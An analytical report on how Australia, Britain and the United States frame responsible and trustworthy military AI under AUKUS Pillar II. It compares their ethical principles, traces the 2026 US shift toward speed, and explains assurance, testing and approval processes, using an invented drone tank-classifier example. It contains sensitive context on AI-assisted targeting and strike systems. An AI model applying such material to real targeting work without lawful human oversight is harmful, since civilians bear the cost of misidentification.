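# Responsible and trustworthy military AI in AUKUS Pillar II

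## What AUKUS Pillar II is and what the partners promise about AI

AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three governments announced it on 15 September 2021 to strengthen deterrence. According to CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, they aim to do this through more capable submarine forces and closer cooperation on advanced defence technology. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the partners work together on other military technology. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* lists six fields: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonic weapons together with defences against them.

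Pillar II also uses AI in areas other than the one devoted to it. In the Australian Defence Ministers' *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023), the three countries' defence ministers described shared algorithms that process data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. They also described Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), a series of trials in which the partners share AI models and uncrewed vehicles, and gave "precision targeting" as one of its purposes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS statement* (2024) reports that the partners had quickly built and deployed joint algorithms "to find and fix targets for strike" (fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is), so whether such software deserves trust depends partly on whom it leads armed forces to attack.

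### Who runs the AI work

Each country runs its share of Pillar II through its own defence ministry. In Britain, the Defence Secretary is the minister responsible for AUKUS as a whole, and the ministry's top civil servant, the Permanent Secretary, is the most senior official working on it, according to a 2023 ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. In Australia, a division for defence trade, regulation and AUKUS advanced capabilities leads the work, its head, David Nockels, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026).

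Two trilateral bodies oversee the technical work. The Advanced Capabilities Executive Group, made up of senior figures, reviews progress. The International Joint Requirements Oversight Council, co-chaired by the countries' vice chiefs of defence, identifies military needs that all three share. AI has its own group, the AUKUS AI and Autonomy Working Group. Its UK lead, according to a UK government news story on one of the RAAIT trials, was Commodore Rachel Singleton, then head of the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, the UK defence ministry's AI hub.

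The participants in the first joint trial, held in April 2023, give a fair idea of who does the practical work. The UK Ministry of Defence lists them in *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The ministry's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), organised the trial, and the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre took part. Australia sent Dstl's counterpart, the Defence Science and Technology Group, and army personnel. The US participants were the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, an air force laboratory and an army centre for ground vehicles. Suppliers included Boeing and the British firm Blue Bear. Dstl is also involved in work beyond RAAIT. Dstl (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time.

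Most of these are research organisations. Each country's procurement and command authorities decide whether to buy a system or use it in war, so the ministers said in December 2023 that they aimed to integrate RAAIT into "national programs".

### The terms, with one example

The partners' promises use terms from engineering and law, which are easier to follow with an invented example. In this one, an army equips a drone with an image classifier, a program that labels pictures of vehicles with words such as "tank" or "truck". Its developers trained it on thousands of photographs that people had already labelled.

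*Test and evaluation* means running a system under set conditions, measuring what it does, and judging whether that is good enough for its intended use. Suppose testers show the classifier 1,000 new pictures, 100 of tanks and 900 of trucks. It finds 95 of the tanks and mistakes 18 of the trucks for tanks, so about one "tank" label in six is wrong. Someone must then judge whether these results are good enough, and the answer will differ between a tool that sorts archive photographs and one that proposes targets.

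*Verification* means checking a system against its written specification. If the army ordered a classifier that finds at least 95% of tanks and mislabels at most 2% of trucks, this one passes. *Validation* means checking whether the system does what its users need in the place where they will use it. Suppose the drone now patrols a road where only 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks and the rest are trucks. At the same error rates, the classifier will find nine or ten tanks and mistake about 20 trucks for tanks, so roughly two of every three "tank" labels will be wrong. It still meets its specification, but it may be useless or dangerous on that road.

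*Assurance* is the wider task of gathering evidence about a system and arranging it into an argument for how much confidence the system deserves. For the classifier, the evidence might include the test counts, the weather and terrain in the photographs, and a record of how operators react to a wrong label. *Retraining* means training the model further on new data, for instance so that it recognises a new type of vehicle. This complicates the argument because the old test counts then apply to a model that is no longer in use. The difficulty is a practical one for the partners, who retrained models in flight during their first trial.

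*Responsible AI* is the broadest of these terms. The partners use it to mean developing and using AI within the law, under stated ethical principles, with a person accountable for the result. An army can use a classifier irresponsibly even if the classifier has passed its tests, for example by deploying it in a city when all the evidence about its performance comes from open farmland.

An *Article 36 review* is a legal check on a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A classifier that steers a missile towards whatever it labels a tank is plainly part of a weapon, but one that catalogues photographs would hardly qualify. Australia and the UK are parties to the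 protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and reviews new weapons under its own defence department's rules.

### The partners' wording

The most detailed language on responsible AI comes from press releases about trials. The UK ministry said the April 2023 trial aimed at "rapidly driving these technologies into responsible military use". Its release and the US Department of Defense's counterpart, *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, both say the partners have been working out how to bring "robust, trustworthy AI and autonomy" quickly into service for complex operations while holding themselves to "shared values of safe and responsible AI".

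The first half of that sentence describes a research goal. The partners want to learn how to field trustworthy systems, and they do not claim that the systems in the trial were already trustworthy. "Robust" is easier to define than "trustworthy". Engineers ordinarily call a system robust if it keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes, and they can test for that. The partners did so in a later trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), in which Australian teams subjected British and American robotic vehicles to interference during missions. Trust depends on who relies on the system and for what, and neither release includes a measure or threshold for it. For example, the classifier above might be trustworthy as an aid to an analyst with an hour to spare but not as a cue to a gunner with four seconds.

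The partners commit to "shared values" without listing them. The phrase presumably refers to the principles each country has published, which overlap substantially. But the partners may agree on a value and still disagree about what it requires. For example, all three ministries may want an AI system's decisions to be traceable but differ over which records a contractor must keep, or for how long.

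The partners' statements also differ on which activities the promise covers. In the British release, Lieutenant General Rob Magowan, then deputy chief of the defence staff for military capability, spoke of "promoting the responsible development and deployment of AI", which covers development as well as use. The American release quotes him at some length but leaves out that remark. By February 2024 the standard sentence had changed. Dstl's news story on TORVICE, *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, drops "shared values" and describes the partners as "adhering to international law and ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI". "Ensuring" is a stronger verb than the earlier text had, while "use" is narrower than Magowan's "development and deployment", although a press officer's choice of noun is weak evidence that the promise itself narrowed.

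Of these promises, only the one to follow international law has content that the partners did not have to supply themselves. The law of armed conflict obliges forces to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and it forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain. Those duties bind the three states whether or not they restate them. In December 2023, the ministers said that all AUKUS collaboration, which includes the submarines as well as the software, proceeds "in full compliance with the partners' respective international legal obligations and commitments". The word "respective" matters because the obligations are not identical. A British official who must carry out an Article 36 review and an American official who works from departmental rules may both be in full compliance. The general rules on attacks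 also don't set an acceptable error rate for a classifier. A commander or a lawyer has to judge in each case whether two wrong labels in three is acceptable, based on what a person or a weapon does with the label.

The ministers themselves have been sparing with this language. They made five joint statements between December 2023 and May 2026 that deal with Pillar II, and in none of them did they use the phrase "responsible AI" or an equivalent. The December 2023 statement does contain a reference to "responsible use", but it concerns space, in a paragraph on radar. In April 2024 the AUKUS Defense Ministers wrote of "networked autonomy, decision advantage, and enhanced strike". The September 2024 statement credits AI with faster data processing and better target identification, and its mention of international law belongs to a general passage on world order. The Australian Defence Ministers'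 *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) is a few paragraphs long, with "near-term warfighting objectives" as the focus for Pillar II. The latest of the five, the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* of May 2026, does not refer to AI at all. (The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since late 2025.)

The missing wording does not show that the partners dropped a policy. Communiqués are short and ministers fill them with announcements, and the 2024 statements already lacked the wording before the US administration changed in January 2025. The specific language about trustworthy and responsible AI appears in trial publicity, which carries less weight than a ministerial commitment. The ministers' own commitment is the general one to obey the law.

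### The question of a joint code

The ministers do not mention a joint AUKUS code of AI ethics or a common standard for assurance in any of the five statements. The three countries probably have some working-level agreement, because in April 2023 their teams developed models together and applied test and evaluation processes to them. They could hardly have done this without agreeing on a method for that work. The ministers acknowledged in December 2023 and April 2024 that much of Pillar II remains classified. An unpublished arrangement may therefore exist, but nobody outside the governments could hold the partners to it.

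The silence on AI assurance is more significant because the ministers did announce plans for common arrangements on other subjects. They have loosened export controls among the three countries and promised comparable security standards for the transfer of sensitive technology. They agree shared requirements through the oversight council. Their procurement chiefs, the National Armaments Directors, ran a tabletop exercise in March 2024 to test national processes for developing, producing and maintaining equipment together. A common way to judge whether a shared AI model is fit for use would be a natural addition to these arrangements.

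For now, the public meaning of "responsible" and "trustworthy" has to come from national rules. This matters in practice because the programme is meant to exchange models. If an Australian team trains a vehicle classifier for a British drone, British rules govern whether British forces may use it, but Australia holds much of the evidence those rules require about the training photographs and test conditions. The arrangement can work if the two countries ask for similar evidence and share it. Each time one partner retrained a model, the others would have to start the process again.

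### Pillar II in late 2026

The partners have shifted their public emphasis from AI trials towards undersea vehicles. In May 2026 the ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", to develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027. The uses they listed include guarding seabed infrastructure, surveillance and strike. In October the Australian government revealed payloads for the Ghost Shark and Speartooth undersea vehicles and the BlueBottle, some of which will go to Maritime Big Play Pacific, a Pillar II exercise in San Diego. Possible payloads include supply caches, aerial drones and sea mines, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), and the government plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over the decade on autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare.

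10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) announced on 22 September 2026 that Britain and the United States were starting work on an AI and autonomy partnership, which does not include Australia. It pairs the UK ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The two are to speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities", building on technology from AUKUS, and the UK government presented the effort as part of using AI responsibly. The announcement also reported that Excalibur, a 12-metre British undersea drone that Downing Street counts as part of the AUKUS programme, had fired a torpedo the week before. An uncrewed vessel is not necessarily controlled by AI, so the firing is not evidence for or against the trustworthiness of AI.

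The word "trusted" is slightly weaker than the "trustworthy" of 2023, because people can rely on a system without having good grounds to. The government's description of the partnership includes no test for whether a capability is either. Common UK-US test methods could later become AUKUS methods, or they could leave Australia with a second set of expectations to meet. The announcement has too little detail to tell which.

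At the end of 2026, the programme is mostly under pressure to deliver. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Bryce Barros argues that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment in military users' hands. Barros would measure Pillar II by the time from an agreed need to first fielding, and by demonstrated performance against requirements the partners have agreed. Measuring performance this way would at least give the three countries a shared standard for evaluation. But a fielding deadline tends to shorten the time for gathering evidence, and how much evidence each country requires depends first on its own principles.

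## The three national sets of principles and where they differ

The United States adopted ethical principles for military AI in February 2020, Britain in June 2022 and Australia in March 2026. Each country has five principles, several with similar names, but a system that satisfies one list may not satisfy the others.

### The American and British lists

Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, adopted five principles that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended. They apply to both combat and non-combat uses of AI. *Responsible* means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. *Equitable* means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. This would include bias in a vehicle classifier that misses one army's trucks because few of them appeared in its training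 photographs. *Traceable* means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. *Reliable* means that each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. *Governable* means that engineers design a system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences. They must also build in the ability to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

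The British principles are in an annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which followed more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. Under *human-centricity*, officials must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of military action, throughout its life. The ministry wants these effects to be as positive as possible "while taking account of military necessity". *Responsibility* calls for clear human responsibility for each element of a system and a defined means of controlling it. *Understanding* means that people who work with a system know enough about it for their role, including when not to use it. *Bias and harm mitigation* requires those in charge to act against unintended bias and harm, including when a system learns or moves to a new setting. *Reliability* requires a system to be demonstrably reliable,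 robust and secure, and the ministry to keep reviewing and testing its performance.

The ministry wanted these principles to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and it thought that not using AI might be unethical in some cases.

### Australia's 2021 method and its 2026 policy

Australia started early but was the last of the three countries to adopt its principles. In 2019 its Defence Science and Technology Group held a workshop in Canberra for about 100 people from the armed forces, industry, universities and elsewhere. The workshop led to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published in 2021. The report is organised around five questions: who is responsible for AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. It also offers project teams a checklist, a risk matrix for ethical problems, and a template for contractors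 on larger programmes to plan how they will meet legal and ethical requirements.

The Australian document was a research report, not departmental policy, so a project team could ignore it without breaking a rule. Its status explains an apparent contradiction in CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a 2021 comparison of allied approaches from a Georgetown University research centre. CSET placed Australia, with France, among the allies whose approach was already "articulated", but described the United States as the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence.

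Australia gained an official text in March 2026, when its Department of Defence published *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (copyright dated 2025). The policy requires lawful use, adherence to five principles, and controls in proportion to the risk. It covers both weapons and office software, from research to decommissioning. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, follows its own ethical framework.

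The first of the five principles, *accountable*, requires personnel to exercise informed judgement and care, and every outcome to be attributable to "an identifiable Defence official". *Bias and harm mitigation* requires systems to be designed so that people can detect, correct and mitigate unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably anticipate. *Explainable* means that people can trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs and can interact with the system meaningfully. *Human-centric* requires officials to consider the planned, likely and potential impact on people. *Reliable and secure* means that a system performs reliably in well-defined uses, withstands change or interference, and provides for the risk of failure.

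The department names the government's 2019 AI ethics framework and 2024 policy on AI as the sources that informed its principles. It does not list the 2021 method among its related documents. The new text has clear counterparts to the method's questions about responsibility and traceability, but not to its practical tools, and it offers no checklist.

### Where the lists match

| Subject | United States (2020) | United Kingdom (2022) | Australia (2026) |
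|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a system | Responsible: personnel exercise judgement and care and remain responsible | Responsibility: clear human responsibility for each element, with defined means of control | Accountable: an identifiable defence official answers for every outcome |
| Bias | Equitable: deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge act against unintended bias and harm | Bias and harm mitigation: the design lets people find and correct what they could reasonably anticipate |
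| Understanding | Traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit methods, data and documents | Understanding: people know enough for their role and can audit the system or its outputs | Explainable: people can trace how inputs relate to outputs |
| Reliability | Reliable: defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | Reliability: demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Reliable and secure: defined uses, resilience, provision for failure |
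| Stopping a system | Governable: ability to disengage or deactivate it | No separate principle; human control comes under responsibility | No separate principle; provision for failure comes under reliability |
| Effects on people | No separate principle | Human-centricity: assess good and bad effects on people | Human-centric: consider planned, likely and potential impact |

The largest gap is that neither the British nor the Australian principles require that someone be able to disengage or deactivate a system. British policy requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised", but people can exercise that control by setting limits in advance. The ministry's example is a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. A crew could restrict such a weapon to a certain area and type of target and still have no way to stop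 an engagement that has begun.

Under the Australian text, a shutdown control would be one natural way to provide for "the risk of failure", but a backup sensor might also count. The Australian duty to mitigate harm covers only harm that people could reasonably anticipate, whereas the American requirement is most useful when a system does something nobody foresaw.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which all three governments have endorsed, narrows this gap. The declaration began as a US initiative and gives disengaging or deactivating a misbehaving system as an example of a suitable safeguard. The Australian department presents its policy as a way of carrying out the declaration. An Australian engineer could therefore cite official support for an off switch, but an example in a non-binding declaration is a weak basis for rejecting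 a system that lacks one.

The three countries' rules on understanding AI systems differ more than they appear to. American staff must be able to audit how a system was developed, including the sources of its data. The UK ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are "black boxes" and allows an audit of "either the systems or their outputs", to whatever level satisfies the people formally accountable. Australia requires the relationship between inputs and outputs to be traceable, which could mean either that a log showing which photograph produced which label is enough, or that someone must be able to explain why the model chose that label. The stricter requirement is often impossible to meet with a large neural network. The Australian department does not say which it means, and a contractor would need to know before choosing a model.

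### The American change of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued a six-page memorandum setting out an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and set up seven priority projects to lead the effort. One is to develop AI agents for uses ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

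The clearest judgement about risk, in the passage headed "Speed Wins", is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth ordered officials to measure how quickly the priority projects deploy AI. He also told them to arrange with suppliers for the forces to get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

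Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. Defense One (2026), a US news outlet, counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy is meant to eliminate. That goes somewhat further than the memorandum, which discusses responsible AI and blockers in separate passages. However, Hegseth's list of areas with blockers includes test and evaluation, certification, and "other policies" that slow experiments and fielding. The department uses testing to find out whether a system is reliable, so its inclusion may matter more in practice than the rhetoric about ethics. The UK ministry had taken the opposite view in 2022, that making AI safe and reliable does not impede innovation.

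In the section on responsible AI, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers often attach their own terms of use to a model, and the clause limits what those terms can forbid. A company that bans target selection, for example, would have to drop the ban or lose the contract. The clause does not require the department to use a model in every lawful way, or prevent it from keeping stricter rules for itself.

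In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth went further and said that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reproduces the remarks. Truthfulness and security cover part of what the 2020 list calls reliability. The definition has no equivalent of traceability or of the ability to shut a system down, and it leaves most of the list's other requirements to the law.

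### A lawful use that fails a principle

The law alone is not enough, as the drone and classifier from the earlier example show. Suppose an army sends the drone, which has passed its legal review, to attack a remote desert airfield. Reconnaissance has confirmed that there are no civilians, no ambulances and nobody trying to surrender. Every vehicle belongs to the enemy force, so a truck is as lawful a target as a tank, and the classifier's tendency to confuse the two does not make the attack unlawful. But the supplier kept no record of the classifier's training photographs, and the operator cannot recall the drone after launch.

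The attack can comply with the law of armed conflict, which has no rule about keeping training records. It still fails two of the American principles, because nobody can audit the data or disengage the drone. A British official might accept it based on tests of the classifier's outputs and tight limits on where the drone may fly. An Australian official could accept it under the lenient reading of "explainable" if the drone logs each image and label, but would still need to be satisfied with the provisions for failure.

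The missing records start to matter when a commander wants to send the same drone to a road with civilian traffic. Without knowing which trucks the model was trained on, the commander has little basis for predicting which trucks it will mistake for tanks.

### What remains in force in the United States

Hegseth's strategy does not mention or repeal the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. But he ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, which could change the principles without an announced repeal.

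The directive, last revised in January 2023, regulates but does not ban weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions to this review include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

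The directive was probably still in force in late 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the department should update its definitions rather than replace them, which implies that they still stood. In June, President Trump had also ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster, as *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported. Because the directive is departmental policy, not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board appears to have the power to waive its requirements for particular programmes while it remains in force.

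The standing of the 2020 principles is less certain. The 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with them, so they should continue to bind weapon programmes unless the directive is amended. For other uses of AI, they rest on Esper's memorandum and later guidance, all of which Hegseth told officials to realign. He also said in his speech, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", which is hard to reconcile with the principle that AI should be equitable. The department could keep the substance of that principle, because a classifier that misses one army's trucks is not "objectively truthful" either. Most likely, the principles survive formally but have lost most of their political support.

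British policy on autonomous weapons is stricter than Australia's. The UK Ministry of Defence says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, and it opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Australia's 2026 text does not rule out such weapons. Under it, the responsible official chooses a suitable "control model" for each system, with examples ranging from direct human oversight to machines that team with other machines.

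### How far the partners really disagree

The three governments have some grounds for saying that they agree on the core principles. Human responsibility, bias, understanding and reliability appear in all three lists. All three countries apply their principles throughout a system's life and treat the law as a minimum. In its account of a RAAIT trial at Project Convergence, a US-hosted exercise, the UK government wrote that AUKUS develops AI in a way "that ensures context-appropriate meaningful human control". This is weak evidence of a shared position, because the phrase closely resembles the UK ministry's own vocabulary, while the American directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

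Differences in wording can cause practical problems. CSET warned in 2021 that allies who disagree about their responsibilities may become less willing to share risk in joint operations or to let their forces operate alongside one another. RAND, a US policy institute, examined the obstacles to joint AI development among the three AUKUS countries in a study that an Argentine defence university summarised under the title *Codiseño y codesarrollo de IA*. RAND found that the three were still working out how to integrate AI responsibly. It advised them to "prioritize and streamline approaches to ethically and legally responsible use of AI", and to ease the burden of rules on data sharing and intellectual property.

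Before 2026, the three countries' principles differed in range and in whom they held responsible, which hindered a streamlined approach. Australia's policy has removed much of the difference in range. Australia previously had only a research report, but now all three countries have official lists. Two differences in range remain: Britain and Australia have a principle about effects on people, which the United States lacks, and only the United States has one about shutting systems down.

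The three countries still disagree over responsibility, though their differences are now clearer. The American principle places responsibility on personnel in general. Britain wants it defined for each element of a system, and accepts that some of it may extend beyond the ministry to the companies that build or integrate the parts. Australia wants a named official, the Accountable Officer, at every stage. Suppose an Australian team trains a classifier, an American company integrates it, and a British drone then attacks the wrong vehicle. Under Australia's text, an Australian official would answer for the model. Under Britain's, the British duty holder who accepted the system would answer for it, and perhaps the company would too. These answers are compatible only if the partners have agreed beforehand who tells whom about the model's known weaknesses. Shared principles would not resolve differences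 in data either. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* points out that partners who hold different data can end up with systems that behave differently in the same conditions.

RAND's advice therefore still holds, but the main source of difference is now the American priority on speed. By the time Australia adopted principles close to the American list of 2020, the US defence secretary had already told his department to put speed first. The partners must already recheck a shared model each time it is retrained, and they will have to do so more often if American forces replace it within 30 days of each new release.

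## How a system is meant to be assured and approved for use

An official deciding whether a retrained model is still fit for use needs to know what its developers tested, where the results apply and what could still go wrong. British and American defence engineers recommend setting this out in an assurance case, a written argument that links claims about a system to evidence. Each country has its own procedure for deciding who accepts the remaining risk.

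### How the argument works

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), nicknamed the "Biscuit Book", is a short introduction for non-specialists. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose a more formal process for the US Department of Defense, where most of them work. The earlier drone classifier example shows how the two approaches fit together.

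Kapusta and colleagues begin the argument for every system with the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. This claim is too broad to test, so developers break it into narrower ones. One might be that in daylight, over open farmland, the classifier finds at least 95% of tanks and mislabels at most 2% of trucks. Another might be that operators notice a wrong label before anyone fires.

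Developers then collect evidence, some of it about how they built the system, such as whether several people labelled the same photographs and compared their answers. Most of the rest comes from testing the finished product. Testers should include pictures from a faulty camera and pictures that an enemy has altered to fool the model. Dstl also wants them to look for results that count against the system, and warns that a team that finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough.

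Each claim holds only under certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the classifier, these would include terrain, weather, altitude and type of camera. Someone must then explain why the test results should carry over to real use. Writing about AI agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) call this argument the weak link, because claims and evidence without it give only the appearance of assurance. The same can happen with a simple classifier if, for example, all the test photographs date from summer. The 95% figure may then be accurate but give a commander little information about how the classifier performs on tanks under snow.

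Testing can't remove all risk, so someone has to accept what remains. Dstl advises officials to consider how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and how widely and for how long the forces will use the system. For example, if a drone passes 200 trucks a day and mislabels 2% of them as tanks, it makes four errors a day, and fifty such drones make 6,000 in a month. Kapusta and colleagues require a project to obtain formal acceptance of its assurance case, but they set no acceptable error rate and let each organisation choose who decides. Dstl described how much assurance is enough as "an unanswered question".

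The case also goes out of date. Kapusta and colleagues recommend that teams monitor a system in service and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Dstl calls for new tests each time the data, algorithm or hardware changes. Even moving an unchanged model to a smaller onboard computer can alter its answers, because the computer may store numbers less precisely. AI agents pose a harder problem because an agent that remembers earlier missions can behave differently without any new software release. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest specifying when the evidence expires and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty.

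### Why the operator belongs in the test

A classifier's score doesn't measure how well people use its labels. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues for testing the classifier and its operator together. It points out that a system whose algorithm is 95% reliable may do worse in practice than one whose algorithm is 90% reliable, if operators struggle to correct the first system's mistakes. The paper's five contributors come from the three AUKUS countries and Singapore, and include a Dstl specialist and an Australian Army officer.

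A weaker algorithm can leave fewer errors than a better one if its display is clearer. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 labels, the better algorithm gets 50 wrong. Its display is confusing, so operators catch only 10, leaving 40 errors. The weaker algorithm gets 100 wrong, but its clearer display helps operators catch 80, leaving 20. This example assumes that operators never overrule a correct label. In reality they sometimes do, and Helmer and colleagues say that evaluators often fail to account for it.

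Testing people is slow, and for most systems developers can recruit only tens of operators, whereas they can run an algorithm on many thousands of pictures. If 20 operators each judge ten labels from the 95%-accurate algorithm, they will see about ten mistakes in total, too few to measure reliably how often operators catch them. Testers could plant more mistakes, but operators who keep seeing errors will probably check more carefully than they would in service. Helmer and colleagues know of no validated simulation that could replace the human participants.

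According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the ministry's outside ethics advisers in December 2025 that a wrong output from a decision aid causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards should therefore concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the machine.

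### Britain: risk ratings and senior officers

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), turns the 2022 principles into duties for staff. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

A project team assesses the ethical risks at the start and again when a material change alters them. It rates each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its risks, and the rating determines who has to approve that use.

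| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committees on joint requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. This rewards good engineering, but a team that overestimates its safeguards may send a dangerous system to an approver who is too junior. Weapons, other uses of force, and novel or contentious uses get special attention, but the team must refer these projects to the ministry's AI policy unit only if the level of risk warrants it.

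The testing rules are stricter. Teams must keep separate data for training a model, testing it during development and verifying it afterwards, and a separate team must do the verification. Teams that retrain a model must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because learning to recognise a new vehicle may make it worse at recognising the old ones. If a system in use goes outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

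Each of 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who answers for its governance of AI. Each year the organisations must send the second permanent secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) makes clear that RAISOs do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring individual ones. An annual statement is therefore evidence that an organisation has suitable procedures, and an auditor would have to go to the project team for evidence about a particular classifier.

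Outsiders can see only part of this system. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards developed with Dstl, lists the ministry's ethical risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the public. Suppliers have a newer guide, the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that it contains templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which cover the risks of the wider system. The handbook's material on law and ethics was still in development when he wrote.

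### Australia: a named officer and a written handover

Australia's 2026 policy relies more on individuals. Each stage has a named Accountable Officer, who might be the manager of an AI capability or its design authority. Before handing over, this officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer, including how people are to control the system. Officers may delegate tasks but must record the delegation and stay accountable. They also remain accountable for their own decisions after handing over.

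The Australian Department of Defence requires proportionate controls, including testing, reviews after incidents, and a clear chain of custody. It has no public equivalent of Britain's risk ratings, so a reader can't tell which systems need a decision at a senior level.

Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when a weapon that uses AI needs an Article 36 review. The policy allows for reviews throughout a system's life, but does not say that retraining triggers one. If retraining lets a model recognise a new kind of target, a lawyer would have to judge whether the weapon has changed enough to need another review.

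### The United States: more guidance, fewer testers

American requirements depend heavily on whether the AI is part of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and further testing after changes, in addition to the senior approvals and legal reviews described earlier.

For AI more generally, the department issued its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* in June 2022. It assigned work under six headings, including governance, requirements and forces' trust in the AI they use. In November 2023 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office added a voluntary toolkit for checking a project against the ethical principles from planning to use. Kapusta and colleagues' framework came from the same office but is still a proposal. They acknowledge that programmes need more detail to apply it.

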